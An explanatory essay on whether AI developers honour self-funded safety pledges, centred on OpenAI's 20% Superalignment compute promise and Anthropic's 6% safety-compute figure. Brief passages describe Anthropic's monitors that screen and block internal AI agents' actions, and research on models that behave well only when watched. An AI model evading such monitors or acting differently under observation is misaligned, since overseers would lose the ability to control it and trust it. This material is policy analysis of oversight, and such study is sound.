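# Whether AI developers' self-funded safety commitments are honoured in practice

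## What a self-funded safety commitment is and how to test one

A self-funded safety commitment is a promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to support safety work with its own revenue, computing power, shares or staff time. Safety work means research, testing and safeguards meant to reduce harm from AI systems. It ranges from checking whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon to studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than they are, though people in the field disagree about what counts as safety work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both made such promises.

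A self-funded safety commitment is a company's voluntary promise to pay for safety work itself. The company usually words the promise, decides which of its activities satisfy it and keeps the only full set of accounts. A levy, by contrast, is a compulsory charge on an industry that the law sets and a public body collects, so somebody outside the firm knows what it owes and can pursue it for the money. With a self-funded commitment, anyone checking whether the company paid first has to work out what it owed, which is a large part of the difficulty.

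### Four forms of promise

A company can promise a share of its computing power, or "compute". The best-known case is OpenAI's promise, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), of 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". The company then owes chip time rather than cash, mostly to its own researchers.

A commitment can also promise money, either as a fixed sum or as a share of revenue. In a fast-growing firm, the two can yield very different amounts. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A hypothetical pledge of 1% of revenue would have cost it about $12 million in the earlier period and $163 million in the later one. If the pledge had instead been a fixed $12 million in each period, its share of revenue would have fallen from about 1%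 to less than 0.1%.

A developer may promise company shares instead of cash. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), a news site's summary of the prospectus Anthropic filed for its public offering, reports that 5% of the company's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". At the valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that Hindustan Times cites, those shares would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion on paper. The fund would have to sell shares or borrow against them before it could pay researchers, and the price may have changed a lot by then. A public benefit fund could also spend on many things besides safety, so the shares are a safety commitment only to the extent that the fund's rules tie the money to safety work.

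Finally, a company can promise staff or procedures. One example is Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* commits the company to giving evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It is fairly easy to find out whether the evaluators have arrived, but much harder to say whether the company has spent enough on them. The promise sets no amount, so two evaluators for a month and thirty for a year would both satisfy it.

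### Why so many of the promises concern compute

Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips, measured in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or money. Researchers with an idea about how to train or test a model generally have to run it on chips to find out whether it works, and have to wait if no chips are free. Anthropic has called compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" (the most capable models of their day), and OpenAI has called durable access to it "the strategic advantage".

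Both firms have commercial reasons to say this, but the accounts support it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, examined the published finances of two Chinese developers. MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development (R&D) and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million respectively in the first half of that year. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Anthropic is rougher because it relies on press reports. It puts spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except serving customers.

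Safety researchers draw on the same pool of chips as everyone else. OpenAI's 2023 research plan included deliberately training misaligned models (models whose behaviour departs from what their makers intend) to see whether its tests would catch them. That work requires chips, and without them even a good safety team can't run most of the experiments that would settle its arguments.

Research compute is the share of a company's computing power used for experiments and for training models. The rest runs finished models to answer customers' questions, which engineers call inference. Most research compute does not go to the enormous final training runs that outsiders tend to picture. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% at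 Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax over slightly later periods. The remainder went on small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. This makes safety promises harder to verify, because analysts can often estimate the size of a training run once the model is out, but they have no comparable way to measure many small experiments, whether those concerned deception or faster code.

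### Five questions that decide whether a company kept its promise

Testing a self-funded safety commitment means asking what counts as safety work, what total any promised percentage refers to, over what period the company will pay, whether the spending is additional, and who checks. If a promise leaves any of these questions open, the company and its critics can both describe it accurately and still disagree about whether it was kept.

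Testing a safety commitment starts with defining safety work. OpenAI's 2023 announcement named reinforcement learning from human feedback as a current technique for aligning AI. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. It is also part of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. A company that counts it as safety work can report a large safety budget without changing anything it does, while one that counts only research with no commercial use will report a small one. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reported Anthropic's own figure that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, and the figure would have been higher if it had counted that work as safety.

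The base of a percentage commitment is the total from which the percentage is taken, and it can easily change in retelling. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* changed the base in the Anthropic finding to the company's "computing resources" and the safety work to "safety monitoring". The difference between research compute and all compute can be large. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so 20% of its research compute would have been about 10% of its total compute. At Z.ai, which had few customers to serve, 20% of research compute would have been about 19% of the total.

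Even the word "secured" is ambiguous, because it can include computing capacity that a company has contracted for but is not yet using. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity (companies often describe data centres by the electrical power they draw). At the end of 2025, the company was using about 1.9 gigawatts. A fifth of the contracted capacity would be 2 gigawatts, more than everything OpenAI had been running four months earlier.

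The unit in which a commitment is set also matters. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025 when measured in electrical power, but Epoch AI estimates that it quadrupled when measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick. Commitments to a fixed number of chips, amount of power or sum of money can therefore start out equal and become less so every year.

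The period is in one respect the simplest of the five, because it fixes the earliest date for a final verdict. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, put the end of its four years at mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Before that date, a critic can say that a company is behind schedule only if it published a schedule. The period also interacts badly with the base, as an example will show.

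### One sentence, three amounts

Suppose a firm announces, "We will dedicate 20% of our compute to safety over four years." It has 100 units of compute in the first year, where one unit is a year's use of a fixed number of chips, and its compute triples every year. Over the four years, it has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units to use. This growth rate is realistic, since OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that.

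| Year | Holdings | A fifth of each year's holdings | A fifth of the first year's holdings, every year | A fifth of the first year's holdings, once, in four instalments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 900 | 180 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of all compute | | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |

All three columns fit the announcement. The total is 800 units if "our compute" means whatever the firm has at the time. It is 80 if the phrase means what the firm has today and the safety researchers keep a fifth of that for four years. It is 20 if a fifth of today's compute is a single amount to be handed over during the four years. A firm that delivered 20 units could truthfully say it had kept its word, though a critic who had expected 800 would find it 97.5% short.

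Much of the difference between the three readings comes from growth in the firm's holdings. If holdings stayed at 100 units, the first two readings would both give 80 units and the third would give 20. If holdings grew fourfold a year, the pace Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives for Anthropic's compute spending, the first reading would give 1,700 units, while the second and third would still give 80 and 20.

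More careful wording would help, though perhaps less than hoped. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" seems to rule out the largest reading of its pledge, but the South China Morning Post still described the compute as "secured over the next four years", while The Decoder described it as "today's secured computing power".

### Whether the money is extra, and who would know

Additionality is the amount of spending that would not have happened without the promise. Suppose a firm was already spending 15 units a year on safety when it promised 20. If it spends the 20, it has kept its promise, and the promise has added 5. But if it took those 5 from testing its current products, and that testing was also safety work, the promise has added nothing.

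Nobody can observe what a developer would have spent on safety without its commitment, so in practice people compare its spending with the past. This can mislead when a firm is growing fast, because a firm that triples in size and holds safety's share of spending constant will triple its safety spending without any promise. A fairer test is whether safety's share of total spending rose, though it might have risen anyway. OpenAI made an additionality claim in 2023 when it described its new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models. Checking that claim would require figures for the existing work before and after.

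Additionality is hard to establish because money is fungible, which means that earmarked funds can replace other money for the same purpose and leave the total unchanged. Suppose a company gives a university $10 million for research that its own staff used to do, then cuts the staff budget by $10 million. The university is better off, but the field as a whole has gained nothing. Compute is also highly fungible, since the same chips can run safety experiments or serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) noted that Anthropic's prospectus described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how the company decides the split. Pooling chips is a sensible way to run a data centre, but it makes an earmark on part of the pool weak evidence of how much compute goes to safety in total.

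Self-funded safety research also competes with paying customers for compute. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute". A company in that position could often have sold the chip-hours it uses for safety research, and a manager who is short of capacity in a busy week can take them from that research.

Outsiders struggle to check these commitments. Denain and Wu observe that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and they found share-offering documents the best source so far. Without disclosure, even a company's total compute is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the compute that Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A fifth of that could be anywhere from about 200,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate doesn't show what the chips were used for. Anthropic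 has proposed compute allocation as a regular public measurement and plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor such figures, which until then are self-reported.

### Pledged, approved and paid

A promised sum passes through three stages. A company pledges money when it announces the amount, the company or a foundation acting for it approves money when it assigns a specific sum to a specific recipient, and the money is paid only when the transfer has gone through. For example, two years into a five-year pledge of $100 million, $40 million might have been approved and $15 million paid. A headline could accurately use any of these three figures, but the largest will usually appear first because the company announces it first.

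Many funders pay in instalments, so a gap between the amounts approved and paid can simply reflect the payment schedule. Scheduling is a weaker explanation for a large gap between the amounts pledged and approved that persists for years.

The same stages apply to compute, with small changes. The company announces a share of its compute, then gives a team a quota of chip time, and then the team runs its experiments or fails to use the quota because it was not ready. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's 2023 pledge failed at the second stage. Half a dozen sources said the new team never received its allocation, though OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute". A pledge of stock needs one more step, because the fund that receives the stock still has to sell it and spend the money on somebody's work.

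Some people who have examined the developers' record conclude that the developers broke their promises, because the compute and money they announced did not reach the people who were supposed to use it. Others conclude that the developers do pay for safety work, but from their general research and product budgets, so anyone looking for a separate safety fund will miss most of the spending. Still others conclude that voluntary self-funding is unreliable whatever a company intends, because the company decides what it owes, keeps the accounts and has to keep up with rivals.

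## The case that developers break these promises

The accusation that AI developers break their safety promises rests mainly on one episode at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team it had created to lead that research, and people familiar with the team's work told a reporter that the team had never received close to that share. This episode is a better test than most because OpenAI's promise included a number and several insiders described what happened next.

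### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI named the team Superalignment and put Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, in charge. The team worked on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That wording was still on the company's website in September 2026, more than two years after OpenAI dissolved the team.

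OpenAI also made the promise in a shorter form in the announcement, saying it was "starting a new team" and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Much of the later argument is about whether "this effort" meant the team or the problem.

Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI was already paying those people to do related work, so the compute was a large part of what the new team added.

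OpenAI has stated the pledge more loosely elsewhere. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record kept by a service that monitors company policies, quotes an OpenAI safety page as saying the company has established a Superalignment team, "committing 20% of our compute to solving it". That version doesn't give the date at which the compute is counted or the period over which it will be used, so a reader could take it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI runs. ConductAtlas recorded the passage in May 2026, but it used a web archive and had only just begun tracking the page, so the wording may be years old. If the page was still live by then, OpenAI seems more likely to have neglected to update it than to have meant to deceive readers.

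### What happened to the team's requests for chips

The main evidence against OpenAI is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which Fortune published four days after Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work gave Kahn a fairly specific account of how the promise failed.

OpenAI gave its researchers chips through a compute budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team received an ordinary quarterly allocation, far below 20%, and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

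The refusals show that the team asked for more compute than it got. This rules out the possibility that it used less than its employer promised only because it hadn't yet hired enough people or designed enough experiments, which can easily happen with a new research team. The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike supported part of this account on the record when he wrote, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute".

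Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever voting in favour, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If that person is right, OpenAI hardly began to carry out its promise. If the shortage came mostly from Sutskever's absence, the promise had depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues, and the public would probably not have understood a four-year commitment that way.

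The six people familiar with the team's work spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it, though Altman said the company had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork. The risk the six took in talking to a reporter makes their accounts more credible. But the team had only about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, so they probably knew many of the same things from the same meetings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than six separate observations would be.

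Their evidence also covers only one team's budget. It is good evidence of what Superalignment asked for and received, but Kahn doesn't report how much compute other OpenAI teams were using on the same problem, and OpenAI's eventual defence relies on those teams.

### A promise without a payment schedule

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. But all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

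The late schedule is OpenAI's best defence on the numbers, and it has some basis in the company's research plan. OpenAI wanted to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to have it work on aligning superintelligence. A team following that plan might reasonably need few chips at the beginning and a great many at the end.

But if OpenAI had scheduled most of the compute for the last of the four years, it would surely have told the people who had to plan their experiments around it. The company also aimed to solve the core technical problems within those four years, and such a schedule would have left little time to learn from failed experiments.

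### The 1–2% figure

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman and OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. As Tech Brew reported, the magazine found that the Superalignment team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, less than it was promised, and on the company's oldest hardware.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that the investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) highlights memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. But none of these three accounts traces the 1–2% figure to a particular person or document.

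The figure can't have come from the notes Amodei took at OpenAI, because he left well before the company created the team. Sutskever could have recorded the team's first few months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after November 2023. A figure for the team's whole life therefore more likely came from an interview or some other internal record. It may be accurate, but it is second-hand and its origin is unknown, so it deserves less confidence than the more general claim that the team got far less than a fifth.

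It is also unclear what the 1–2% is a share of. If it is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, it can be compared directly with the pledge. If it is a share of what OpenAI was running at the time, the team received somewhat more than the figure suggests, because the total was growing. If capacity was tripling annually during the team's ten and a half months, it would have averaged about 1.7 times the July 2023 level, and 1–2% of it would be roughly 1.7–3.3% of the original holdings. That is still below the 5% the team would have received under equal instalments, so 1–2% would be on schedule only if most of the compute was due late in the pledge period.

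However, older chips do fewer operations per hour, so if the 1–2% figure counts chips or chip-hours, the team's old hardware gave it a smaller share than that of OpenAI's computing power.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

Two months after Kahn's article, five US senators (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

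The senators' question was useful, but they could have drafted it better. They left out the words "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. They also asked for the real percentage only if OpenAI answered no, so when OpenAI answered yes, it didn't have to give a figure.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold its promise of compute for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). His letter described the commitment as covering at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured". He wrote that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and had never been for one specific team. In discussing the pledge, he did not say how much compute OpenAI had delivered so far.

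Altman made the same claim in public. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that he had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources for "safety measures" after Leike claimed that OpenAI broke its commitment. This account is slightly inaccurate, because Kwon's letter limited the promise to resources that OpenAI had already secured, and in the posts that Kahn quotes, Leike complains of a struggle for compute but does not mention the 20%.

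### Testing the reply against the announcement

Kwon had a point about the team. The 2023 announcement promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but also said that many teams would contribute, so it didn't promise all of the compute to one team. People who say OpenAI formally pledged the whole 20% to Superalignment are relying on the shorter version of the promise and ignoring the longer one.

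Kwon's reply corrects a common misreading of who would get the compute, but it also widens what the compute was for. He wrote of AI safety and of safety efforts across the company, which could include stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. The announcement had put such work in a separate category, alongside efforts against misuse, disinformation and bias, and described the new team's research as additional to it. If safety work on current products counted towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the pledge with work that, according to the announcement, the pledge was supposed to add to.

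The purpose of a commitment matters because a large company does far more broad safety work than work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad). When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, according to Tech Brew, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Spending a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute on safety-adjacent projects could be sensible, but it wouldn't fulfil the commitment the company announced.

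If the compute was always meant for several teams, then other teams should have been working on superintelligence alignment and using the 20% while OpenAI was turning down Superalignment's requests for compute. OpenAI hasn't identified those teams or said how much they received.

Some evidence suggests that the research continued elsewhere. OpenAI reassigned the remaining Superalignment staff within the company. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, said that about 200 people at the company work on safety and that other teams now do some of the disbanded teams' research. His count includes people who build guardrails, investigate misuse and write the rules for how models should behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, counted a narrower group. He told Fortune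 (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems as capable as a person in all areas, only about 16 remained.

These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI could have 200 people on safety broadly defined and few on the problem it named in 2023. Kokotajlo had already left the company, so his count for the summer is presumably second-hand. Neither number is a good measure of compute, since 16 researchers with plenty of chips might run more experiments than 200 without them.

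When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered a different defence. They described an approach that put more weight on rigorous testing of models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. Altman told the New Yorker, in remarks that The Decoder quotes, that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, and that the field changes extremely quickly. That's a respectable argument for revising a research plan, because a company that learns its original plan was a mistake probably shouldn't keep committing chips to it just to be consistent.

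But the idea that OpenAI changed its mind is hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter. OpenAI could have said so, explained why, and published a new commitment. Instead, Kwon told the senators that OpenAI was still keeping the original commitment and had always meant it in the broader sense.

### Whether OpenAI could still keep its word

The four years end in mid-2027, so it would be too early to judge the total even with perfect information. OpenAI has also grown so much that the compute it still owes may be a small share of its current capacity. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which can stand in for what it had secured that July, and a fifth of that is 0.04 gigawatts. If the pledge meant 0.04 gigawatts for a single year, OpenAI could have delivered all of it in one year with about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it was running at the end of 2025. If it meant 0.04 gigawatts in each of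 the four years, delivering it all in one year would have taken about 8%.

These figures are rough, since a broader reading of "secured" would raise the cost and more efficient chips would lower it. Even so, they show why the claim that "OpenAI broke its promise" needs some care. The evidence is strong that OpenAI severely under-resourced the team it had presented as its main effort to solve the problem, but much weaker on whether the company has already spent the full amount on superintelligence alignment or will have done so by 2027.

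Chips delivered late would not help Leike's team. It wanted them in 2023 and 2024, when it had experiments it couldn't run, and it no longer exists.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question from public information. The company hasn't published how much compute it had secured in July 2023, what it counts towards the 20%, or how much it has delivered. Its critics haven't published the quarterly budgets or the rejected requests, and Kahn's article gives no figure for the team's share, only the statement that it never came near the threshold. But OpenAI bears more of the burden of proof, because it made the promise and holds the records, while the people who could contradict it from memory have had to consider the risk to their jobs and shares.

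### Other costly promises

Critics who see a pattern at OpenAI cite an older and much larger promise. According to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation, the company's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, which said that if another developer came closer to safely building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and donate its resources to that rival. Few self-funded commitments could cost more, since the clause covered the whole company. Amodei made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

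The clause applied only under a condition, so this isn't a broken promise in the ordinary sense. But the veto greatly weakened the clause without OpenAI having to withdraw it. The story comes from the private notes of a man who now runs a competitor, although he wrote them while still at OpenAI.

A more recent dispute is over access for outside evaluators. In September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with access like that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed first-phase agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

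Under its arrangement with OpenAI, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, or two person-years of work. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

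The programme is real and voluntary, but it isn't employee-level access as most people would understand the phrase. Zvi noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later and weaker commitment, the White House Accord, without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September. Zvi hoped the pilot would be a step towards the stronger version. It may be, and it is too early to call this pledge broken a few weeks into its first phase. But as in the compute dispute, the company made a strong promise in public and later measured itself against a weaker one.

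### Why the wider commitments can't settle the matter

Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The senators' letter to Altman asked for documentation of how OpenAI planned to meet these commitments.

In these commitments, the companies promised, among other things, to invest in security that would protect their models from theft and to prioritise research on the harms AI might do to society, but they named no sums for either. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to assign sufficient resources to carry them out, but they did not say how much would be sufficient.

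An assessor can sensibly score companies on some items in texts like these, such as whether a developer published a framework by the deadline or set up a way for outsiders to report flaws. But a promise to "invest in security" includes no amount to compare with the company's accounts. A company that spends heavily on security but publishes nothing could score below one that spends very little but describes its programme in detail. Scores based on public documents mostly measure disclosure, which is worth knowing about, but a low score can't show that a company withheld money it had promised, because it never promised a particular amount.

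Developers have also made sacrifices for safety that they had not quantified in advance. OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links OpenAI's pause to a series of such incidents, so the pause may have been partly a repair that the company could hardly have avoided. The pauses are evidence that these companies sometimes give something up for safety, but weaker evidence that they keep promises, since a firm can respond well to an emergency and still neglect a research budget it announced three years earlier.

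### From one company to the rest

The Superalignment case shows that a leading developer can announce a specific safety commitment, with a stated amount and time period, and within a year refuse chips to the team at the centre of it. After one clear failure like this, anyone who treats such an announcement as good evidence of future spending has to explain why the next one will be different.

This evidence doesn't show how often developers in general break their promises, because almost every detailed example involves OpenAI. There are at least two possible reasons for that. OpenAI may be less reliable than its competitors, or it may have been easier to catch, because it promised a percentage where others stated only good intentions, and because its internal conflicts led an unusual number of informed people to leave. The second possibility is a reason not to assume that quieter companies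 do better, since nobody can show that a developer fell short of an amount it never named.

The argument applies best to companies that work the way Kahn's sources described OpenAI working, with one pool of chips, a budget that managers revise every few months, and a safety team that has to ask the same executives as everyone else. A pledge of shares wouldn't fail this way if the shares had already been transferred to an independent fund, because managers couldn't take them back in a busy quarter. For another developer's compute pledge, it is most useful to know who can refuse the safety team's next request and whether anyone outside the company would hear about it.

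## The case that developers do pay for safety work

The Superalignment dispute was about whether one team received the chips that OpenAI had promised. Developers argue more broadly that one team's quota is the wrong measure. They say that most safety work happens while a company trains, tests, secures and monitors its models, and that its general budgets pay for this work, so a company can spend a lot on safety and still have little in a separate safety fund. OpenAI relied on a version of this argument when it told senators that its 2023 pledge covered efforts across the company. The best evidence for the argument comes from Anthropic, which measured how much of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026.

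### Safety work inside ordinary budgets

Monitoring is an example of safety work whose cost is hard to show as a single item in a company's accounts. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A monitoring system screens every action before an agent carries it out. Soni reported that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

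All this takes chips, engineers and reviewers, and most people would call it safety work. But any employer with 30,000 automated engineers would want something similar, if only to prevent mistakes such as deleting the wrong database. An accountant could reasonably file the cost under safety, security or infrastructure.

Developers also argue that customers pay for safety when they pay for reliable products. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank that lets a model handle payments needs it to follow instructions, so the bank's fees help fund work that a safety researcher would want done anyway. If Amodei is right, this part of the safety budget should grow with revenue, whether or not developers keep their promises.

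The strength of this argument depends on what one thinks makes AI safe. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, labels the introduction to Amodei's essay of 30 November "the operational excellence theory of alignment". In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that Anthropic looks good if the world mainly needs operational excellence and companies that care about the future. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. If safety is mostly careful engineering, then spending on it is safety spending, and the developers' case is strong. But if safety also needs research that no customer would ask for, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, a developer could spend heavily on reliability and still neglect much of the work that safety requires.

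The argument that customers give developers a reason to pay for safety work is weakest for the research that Superalignment was supposed to do. A bank will notice if a model sends money to the wrong account, but it probably won't notice whether the developer has a plan for controlling systems much smarter than people.

### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published three sets of measurements, covering the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to the third set, which covered 13–20 July, about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety work.

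Anthropic took that week's research compute and separated safety work from capability work, meaning work that makes models better at tasks. It counted work that served both equally as capability, and left out the compute used by its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The remaining safety work came to about 6% of all research compute.

The rule for counting shared work can change the result a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab spends 1,000 units of research compute in a week: 60 on safety, 100 on work that serves safety and capability equally, and 840 on capability. Anthropic's rule gives 6%. Splitting the shared work evenly would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%. The accounts by Soni and IT之家 don't give the size of the shared category at Anthropic, so the 6% figure is conservative by an unknown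 amount.

The two accounts also describe the rule slightly differently. Soni writes that Anthropic counted work as capability if it advanced safety and capability "equally". IT之家 writes that the safety total left out any work that promoted both. A project that advanced safety more than capability could therefore count as safety under Soni's description but not under IT之家's. Soni's is probably closer to the actual rule, since a reporter is more likely to drop a qualification like "equally" than to invent one.

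In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule for the compute disclosures they want AI companies to publish. They would count work as capability work if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety. Under that rule, the 70% project would count as capability work, and Anthropic's figure would probably fall below 6%. Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they worry about companies disguising capability research as safety work. Someone who wants to know how much safety work is being done has less reason to be so strict and might prefer to see the shared work reported separately.

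Leaving safeguard classifiers out of the count could matter as much as the rule for shared work. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a made-up company that uses 4% of its compute on these classifiers and another 4% on research with minimal effects on capabilities. Leaving out the classifiers would halve that company's apparent safety compute.

Anthropic gave another reason to think 6% understates its effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher might spend a week reading transcripts of a model's mistakes and use hardly any computing power. Safety could easily take up a larger share of Anthropic's staff time than of its compute.

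Safety researchers may use little compute because their work needs little, but the Superalignment episode shows why this can't explain every low number. Managers may also turn down their requests, and safety's share of compute would be the same either way. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how many researchers work on safety and how much compute they asked for.

### What the 12% refers to

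Anthropic's post also gave a figure of about 12%, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni, writing for Reuters, reported that safety work used about 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported instead that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all Anthropic's research compute, which would make the figure unrelated to safety.

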